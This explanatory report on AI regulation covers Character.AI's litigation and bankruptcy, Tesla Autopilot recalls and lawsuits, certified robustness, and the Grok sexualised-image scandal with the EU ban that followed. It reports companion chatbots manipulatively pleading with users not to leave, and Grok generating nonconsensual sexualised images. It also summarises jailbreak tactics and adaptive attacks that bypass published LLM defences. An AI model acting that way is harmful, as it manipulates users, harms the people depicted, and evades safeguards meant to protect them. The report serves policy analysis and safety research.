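In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats, a large change to which the litigation may have contributed. This restriction went well beyond SB 243's reminders. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reported that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with estimated liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million.

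Two days later, 40 state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale. They were concerned about the chatbots' behaviour and the sensitive information users had confided to the chatbots (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). In a separate lawsuit, Kentucky alleges that characters encouraged users to starve and harm themselves, although the journalist who reported on the lawsuit could not reproduce this in his tests (Oberoi, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026).

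Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and other assets. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults' chat histories will pass to the new owner, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

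States are now targeting general-purpose chatbots. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These cases could produce the ruling on speech that the Garcia settlement prevented.

### Free speech, adult choice and benefits

Judge Conway's distinction matters for any rule against manipulation. A missing age check is a defect in the app, but a chatbot's "please don't leave" looks much more like expression within it. If American courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, legislators could probably still require age checks and crisis protocols, but would find it harder to ban emotional appeals. False commercial claims are easier to regulate. Chen and Hiniker note that the FTC obtained an order against the dating company Match Group, which had used notifications about supposed admirers to draw people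 back.

Adults may also want drama, and some choose a jealous or needy character as they might choose a sad film. A regulator that removed every expression of longing would spoil something they enjoy. But this argument applies only to behavior the user chose. The woman whose companion threatened suicide hadn't chosen that, since she had picked a character from a book she hadn't read and he had seemed like a gentleman.

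Many users report benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots reinforce unhealthy attachment, cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who is autistic, felt that his companion understood him better than his family did and considered it well worth $40. These benefits are good reasons not to ban companion apps, but weaker reasons to let companions plead with users who try to end a conversation, because the comfort comes from talking to the companion and doesn't depend on making it hard to leave.

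A narrower rule could still let companion apps offer comfort and drama. When a user clearly says goodbye, the app would have to let them go, unless they had asked for a character who protests. A regulator could test this as De Freitas and colleagues did, by sending each app 200 goodbyes and counting the manipulative replies, and would no longer have to prove that anyone had suffered significant harm. An app with no manipulative replies in that test, like Flourish, could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so a strict limit would need a larger sample.

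## Tesla Autopilot: showing and enforcing robustness

Software that steers a car is harder to test than a companion app. A regulator could send the app 200 goodbyes in an afternoon, but the driving software's worst failures may be tens of millions of miles apart. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead while the driver supervises. The American regulator that investigated it had no legal definition of robustness and no maximum failure rate to apply. Tesla still recalled about two million cars, and a jury later awarded $243 million against the company over a fatal crash.

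### Faults, unfamiliar conditions and attacks

A system is robust if it keeps working correctly when conditions change or someone tries to make it fail. The evidence needed to show robustness depends on what could make the system fail.

Some failures are random, such as when a cable works loose or a memory chip corrupts a number. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails this way by testing many copies of it, and can add a spare because two copies rarely fail at the same moment.

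A system can also fail when every part works but it meets a situation it wasn't designed for. Tesla sells a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely, but the cars' cameras could miss obstacles when covered by snow or condensation. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that Tesla addressed this through software updates. A spare computer running the same software would have made the same mistake.

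An attacker looks for the input that does the most damage. In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put a few small stickers on a road, and Autopilot misread them as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. Millions of miles of ordinary driving provide little evidence about this risk because they don't include such attacks.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers all three causes. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, they should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies. For cybersecurity, providers must guard against tampering with the training data or the model, and against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system err. In the instructions, providers must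 also state the system's accuracy and how they measured it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no thresholds for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. It only requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these three terms either, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in the provisions.

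Without a threshold, compliance can easily become paperwork. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the article into yes-or-no checks, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its system failed those tests.

It makes sense to leave a single number out of the Act, because a failure rate that is tolerable in CV-sorting software would be intolerable in a surgical robot. The harmonised standards should eventually give more detail for particular uses, but most are late. Article 15 would not apply directly to Autopilot anyway, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules. It only requires the Commission to take Article 15 into account when adding AI requirements to those rules.

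### How American regulators find a defect

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, checks some of them afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that the car met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that on the same day the agency opened an audit of the evidence for that statement. One issue is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards didn't apply to a car without manual controls.

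No federal standard specified how reliably Autopilot had to detect a stopped truck. NHTSA could investigate anyway, because a manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if they meet every standard. "Unreasonable" is as vague as Article 15's "appropriate", but NHTSA applies it to crashes that have already happened and has the power to obtain information about them.

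Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was in use shortly before the impact. Drivers can also complain to the agency, and anyone can petition it. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petitioner alleged in September 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding past schools, and included three video links. Sixteen days later, the agency began reviewing whether to grant the petition.

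Investigators can also demand information that only the manufacturer has. In July 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla about a setting that let people use Autopilot for long periods without the usual prompts. William Stopford, a motoring journalist, reported that Tesla faced fines of up to $26,315 a day if it didn't answer by the deadline. When the evidence points to a defect, manufacturers usually agree to a recall. If one refuses, NHTSA can order a recall and defend the order in court.

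### What 956 crashes revealed

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They learned of 510 of these through the mandatory reports. For many of the others, they had video, data logs and data from the car's event recorder.

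They set aside 489 crashes, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in these crashes.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road while Autopilot was steering.
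- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, apparently without noticing, and the car drifted off the road with its cruise control still on.

The frontal crashes were the most damaging for Tesla. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 it was at least five seconds, during which a car at 60 miles an hour covers 440 feet. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks, so Tesla's control was working as designed even though they were not watching the road.

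Autopilot could not handle every hazard, and Tesla relied on the driver as the backup, so robustness depended on the car and driver together. Experiments on human oversight of lending and hiring had found people to be a similarly weak backup, and NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design made this weakness worse. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but did little to make sure that drivers paid attention. If a driver nudged the wheel to help, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier and criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control.

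The investigation did not establish how often cars using Autopilot crash, or whether they crash more or less often than cars with unaided drivers. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna and, in most cases, only if an airbag or similar device has gone off. Airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed, so it did not rely on crash counts to compare manufacturers. It based its finding on the pattern of avoidable crashes and the comparison of designs, which are enough to show that Tesla could have built a safer system.

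### A recall by software update

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla sent the remedy over the air, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. According to the notice quoted by Teslarati, a website that covers the company, the update made visual alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from highways. It could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

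NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026. Few recalls that depend on owners booking a repair come close to that rate. But the figure measures how many cars received the update, not whether the update keeps drivers attentive.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 because of the recall, and on the same day it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving cars that had received the remedy and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates outside the recall for what looked like the same problems.

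The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed, because nobody has published how far these cars drove with Autopilot before and after the update. The opt-in is a more serious problem, because the drivers who most need restraining are probably the least likely to choose it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry.

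The agency has also begun investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, which also needs a supervising driver. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into 2.9 million vehicles after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it upgraded a separate inquiry, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that usually precedes a recall, as Insurance Journal reported. The Autopilot inquiry took almost two and a half years to reach a recall. Tesla updates its software every few weeks, so in that time it could have replaced much of what the regulator was examining.

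### The Benavides verdict

A recall doesn't compensate victims, so they have to sue. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was also pressing the accelerator, which had taken the car to 62 miles an hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

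According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it didn't warn McGee about them or brake. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on this road. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He had often got round this by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive.

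Florida courts can find a product defective under either of two tests. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. A plaintiff doesn't have to show a failure rate under either test, but does have to identify something the manufacturer should have done differently.

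Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as driving without looking. But a crash can have more than one legal cause, so McGee's fault did not by itself rule out Tesla's liability. On the duty to warn, Judge Beth Bloom thought the question was whether people would realise the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and Tesla's surveys had found that many consumers believed "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. She let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury.

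In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the judgment against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business lobby, lists the appeal as pending.

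The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash and that the three missing features were not standard in the industry. It adds that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. It also argues that if companies risk huge damages for adding one safety feature without adding others, they may add none.

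The trade-off is real, as NHTSA received many complaints of Teslas braking for no apparent reason, although it closed its inquiry after finding little demonstrated danger. The Chamber's argument is weaker for the other two features. General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, so a reasonable alternative existed even if it wasn't yet common. Causation is the hardest point for the plaintiffs, because their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. The jury seems to have given that some weight, since it assigned Tesla only one third of the responsibility.

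A verdict gives engineers less guidance than a standard would, because the next case may involve a driver who behaved differently. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. Sometimes Autopilot turns out to have had little to do with the crash. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

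### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Defect law starts from injuries that have already happened. To prove beforehand that its cars were safe enough, a company would need a very long test. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how long that test would have to be. They used the American fatality rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the rate to beat.

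Suppose deaths occur independently of each other at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the true death rate per mile is no higher than r, the company's cars must drive far enough without a death that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That distance is about 3 divided by r. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it.

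The same rule gave the 1.5% limit for the companion app Flourish (3 divided by 200), but cars need much more testing because deaths are so rare. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it is about 578 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

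Even a successful test would show only that the cars were no more dangerous than the average American driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or asleep. The result would also apply only to the software and roads in the test. If the company changes the software halfway through, the earlier miles tested the old version. Companies can argue that each update is mostly an improvement, but they need separate evidence for that, such as simulations of past crashes.

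### Waymo's published results

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has come closest to producing this kind of evidence. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no driver can correct the system's mistakes or be blamed for them. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) analysed 56.7 million miles of this driving and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo reports a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles to September 2025.

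Waymo can show a difference in serious injuries because they are much more common than deaths, but its record on deaths is still inconclusive. By September 2025 its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then struck him. Waymo's software seems to have caused neither crash, but a fair comparison has to count both because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes involving blameless drivers. With two deaths in 127 million miles, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 5 per 100 million, more than four times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The true rate may well be far lower, but it would take hundreds of millions more miles to show that.

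The evidence is only partly independent. Waymo employees did most of the analysis, and Waymo supplied the mileage and helped develop the human benchmark. That benchmark matters a great deal because researchers have to estimate how many minor crashes people don't report to the police. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the reports it must file with NHTSA, and journal reviewers have examined the methods. The insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead and found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Injured people have a strong reason to file claims, so Waymo could not easily hide a bad record there, though its staff also co-wrote that study.

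A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American law forbids. Hardly any of its miles involve a school bus, so the fault would barely have affected its injury rate even if the cars had failed to stop every time.

Waymo's record is much better evidence of safety than what Tesla has offered for Autopilot. Tesla publishes the number of miles driven per crash, but it counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, which leaves out most crashes. Autopilot also does much of its driving on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and a human driver prevents some of the crashes it would otherwise cause. Tesla's figure therefore reflects the driver and the road as well as the software.

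### Guarantees against an attacker

Researchers can sometimes use a proof instead of miles driven to show that a system is robust to attacks. The proof gives a certified radius, and any change to the input smaller than that radius provably cannot alter the system's output. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to calculate this radius for software that sorts images into categories, such as types of road sign.

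The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and has the software classify them all. The most common answer becomes the output. A small change by an attacker can't shift the vote much, because the noise largely drowns it out. If the winning category leads by enough, no change up to a certain size can overturn the result:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

- R is the certified radius. It measures the change to the whole image, by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
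- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and p_B is the share for the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the software classifies 99% of the noisy copies as a stop sign and 1% as a speed limit. R is then 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. In practice, the software can only estimate the two percentages from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The user can reduce that chance by making more copies.

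A radius of 1.16 gives little protection. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. Within that radius, an attacker who changed them all equally could alter each by only 0.003, too little for anyone to see. But a sticker covering 100 pixels that shifted their colour values by 0.5 would make a change of about 8.7, more than seven times the certified radius, so the certificate would not cover a trick like the one with stickers on the road.

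Developers can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but the software then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. The proof covers only whether the answer stays the same, so software that mistakes a clean picture of a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still be certified.

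### Why language models have no such certificate

The formula requires a measure of how much an attacker has changed the input, and there is no good one for text. Adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. People who attack chatbots can also write pages of new text, invent a story in which the forbidden answer seems appropriate, or spread a request over several messages. A guarantee for all prompts within five words of a given one would miss nearly every attack they use.

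A chatbot's output is also harder to check than an image classifier's. The classifier picks from a fixed list of categories, so it is clear whether its answer has changed. But a chatbot can word a harmless answer in thousands of ways, so deciding whether a new version is still harmless takes judgment. Usually another AI model makes that decision, and an attacker can try to fool that model too.

Researchers have proved robustness for narrower tasks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that deletes words from a prompt step by step and checks what remains. If the filter flags a harmful request submitted alone, it will provably still flag that request after an attacker adds text to the end, up to a set length. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who rephrase the request, and covering longer additions takes more computation.

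Without a proof that a model is robust, developers rely on testers who try to break it, and these tests can greatly overstate its robustness. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The success rates originally reported for attacks on most of these defences were near zero, but the original tests had used attacks designed without the defence in mind. By adapting their methods to each defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

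## Grok's sexualised images: from a harm to a ban

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X could reply to someone else's photograph and ask the chatbot Grok to undress the person in it. Grok would often post the altered picture for anyone to see. Users hardly had to try, whereas getting past most chatbots' defences takes work. xAI, the company that develops Grok and owned X, had just given the chatbot an image-editing feature. Most of the people in the pictures were women, and some were children.

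The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that material is most clearly illegal when it shows child sexual abuse. If regulators can't enforce the law here, she argues, they will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. Eleven months after the images appeared, neither the British online safety regulator nor the European Commission had reached a decision on them, although the EU had by then banned AI systems that make such images.

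### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images the Grok account posted in that time and scaled up the results.

Each picture in the sample therefore stood for about 230 others, and the figure for children rests on roughly 100 pictures. Chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum and describes all the images as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate supports. CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and not all of these would meet a legal definition of abuse material. It also did not examine users' requests, so the three million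 images may include some that users requested of themselves and some of people who do not exist.

AI Forensics, a research group, began with 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, but such estimates are unreliable for teenagers, and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. *The New York Times* counted only sexualised images of women and conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million over nine days.

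These studies cover what Grok posted publicly on X. They leave out whatever people made in private with the separate Grok app.

### What X changed

X first put the responsibility on its users. In an early January statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Less than a week later X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

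Reuters then tested the new restrictions. Nine of its journalists submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop that could be due to chance. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so refusing them was evidently technically possible.

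In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. This is evidence of poor moderation, but the images may have been made before the restrictions.

Staffing may explain some of this. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

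### Blocks, inquiries and lawsuits

| Who acted | First formal step | Legal route | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | 10 and 11 January | Blocking of access to Grok | Both lifted by 1 February, after promises of safeguards |
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | Online Safety Act | Open, but narrower |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | State law, including on deepfake pornography | Order to stop sent on 16 January; no reported outcome |
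| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | Open |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | 3 February | Data protection law | No reported decision |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | June | Privacy and data protection claim in the High Court | No reported judgment |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest because they only had to cut off access, much as Italy had done with ChatGPT. The blocks also affected everyone who used Grok for harmless purposes, and both governments had to rely on the company's assurances when they restored access.

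Britain has a similar power but uses it sparingly. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before changing its service, tried to prevent people from seeing such content, and removed it quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom would need a court order to have the site blocked, and the court would have to find the order proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm.

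By 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had found that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could in some circumstances open pornography behind X's age gate. This had little to do with the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem at once, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties towards children, without making a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It has promised a further update before the end of the year. If it then believes X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, to which X can respond, so a final decision is unlikely before 2027.

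The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, reports that the Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, and that X must produce a special risk assessment of the chatbot's functions. The Commission also widened a case about X's recommendation systems that it had opened in December 2023.

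X had published three annual risk reports by then. Vergnolle found that none of them treated Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission agrees, it can close a loophole that lets a company leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment, which makes the assessment far less useful.

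An earlier DSA case suggests how long a final outcome could take. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its blue checkmarks. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Asato is suing xAI rather than the platform. She had publicly criticised Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, and users responded by having Grok make sexualised images of her. One was a video that she says showed her being chloroformed before a sexual assault. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that her claim is for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, and that she wants damages and an admission of unlawful conduct. In July she also asked for an order requiring xAI to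 install permanent technical measures against such images of her. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. A judgment in her favour would be the first of these results to bind the company that makes the tool, but the order she seeks would protect only her.

In the United States, plaintiffs accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out standard industry safeguards. No court has yet ruled on either allegation, as far as the public record shows.

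### Why the existing rules fitted poorly

The Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines and services on which users can see one another's content. It therefore applies to X when Grok posts a picture there at a user's request, but generally not to the Grok app when someone makes the same picture alone. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone app. It could only examine whether xAI should have checked users' ages, because services that publish pornography must keep children out.

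By January, Ofcom had already fined one site built to undress people in photographs, but only for lacking robust age checks. Proper checks would have removed the basis for that fine without helping the women in the pictures.

Criminal law now covers part of the gap in Britain. Since 6 February, it has been an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent or to ask for one, but a prosecutor must still identify the individual who did so. Ofcom's newer measures again address distribution. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies they had only weeks left to set up systems to stop intimate deepfakes spreading.

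EU law had similar gaps. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains that the DSA could cover Grok because X had built it into a large platform, but would not cover a separate app that undresses people. An EU directive on violence against women, which member states must apply from 2027, makes it a crime to produce such material and then make it accessible to the public, so it would not cover someone who makes a picture of a colleague and keeps it to themselves. The AI Act required deepfakes to carry a label, which does not help the person depicted. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who negotiated the 2026 amendment, as saying that people perceived a "lacuna in the law".

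Data protection law was the main exception, since it applies to anyone who uses a person's photograph, whether or not they publish the result. The British inquiry opened on 3 February covers Grok's development as well as its use, including whether X and xAI built in adequate safeguards. X also faces an inquiry under the GDPR. In February, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*, a joint statement was issued on behalf of 61 privacy authorities to remind developers that image generators must comply with the law. But data protection law has no rule that specifically forbids a tool for undressing people, so an authority has to argue from general duties such as fairness. The Garante's cases against OpenAI and Replika each took about two years to reach a fine.

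### What the EU has banned

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained nothing about these images. Spain suggested a ban after the Grok scandal. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. The Council added the ban to its negotiating position in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and it took effect on 2 December. Eleven months from scandal to ban is very quick for EU legislation, though authorities can't use the ban to punish anything Grok did in January.

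*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two prohibitions in full. Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law already defines it. This second prohibition applies regardless of consent and includes wholly synthetic material, so the child does not have to exist. The only exception is for conduct that national law permits, for example in police work.

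Recital 12 of the European Union's 2026 regulation explains how the ban applies to images of adults. Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. "Realistic" refers to how credibly the person appears, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a politician even if the setting is the moon, but not a crude cartoon. Editing an existing nude is covered only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity, so brightening the picture or changing its background does not break this rule.

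Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. A woman who posts a beach photograph has therefore not consented to anyone turning it into an intimate image, and an actress who agrees to one generated nude scene has not agreed to a second. A company that sells a system for making intimate images lawfully needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A tick-box for the customer would hardly be enough, since the customer may be the abuser.

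### Who is liable

A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, as the maker of an undressing app does. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second condition matters for Grok and every other general image generator.

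Under this wording, a provider would not be in breach over a single accidental image that nobody can reproduce. But after January 2026, no company can plausibly claim that it could not foresee users trying to undress people in images.

A deployer is liable only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the banned material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected generator to draw furniture is therefore not liable. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for the banned purpose. This is probably too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A man who uses AI at home to undress his neighbour in a photograph would usually be liable under criminal law instead, where it covers what he did.

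National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. Grok would normally fall to the AI Office because xAI makes both the chatbot and its underlying model. Anyone can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Going to court means victims don't have to depend on a regulator's priorities.

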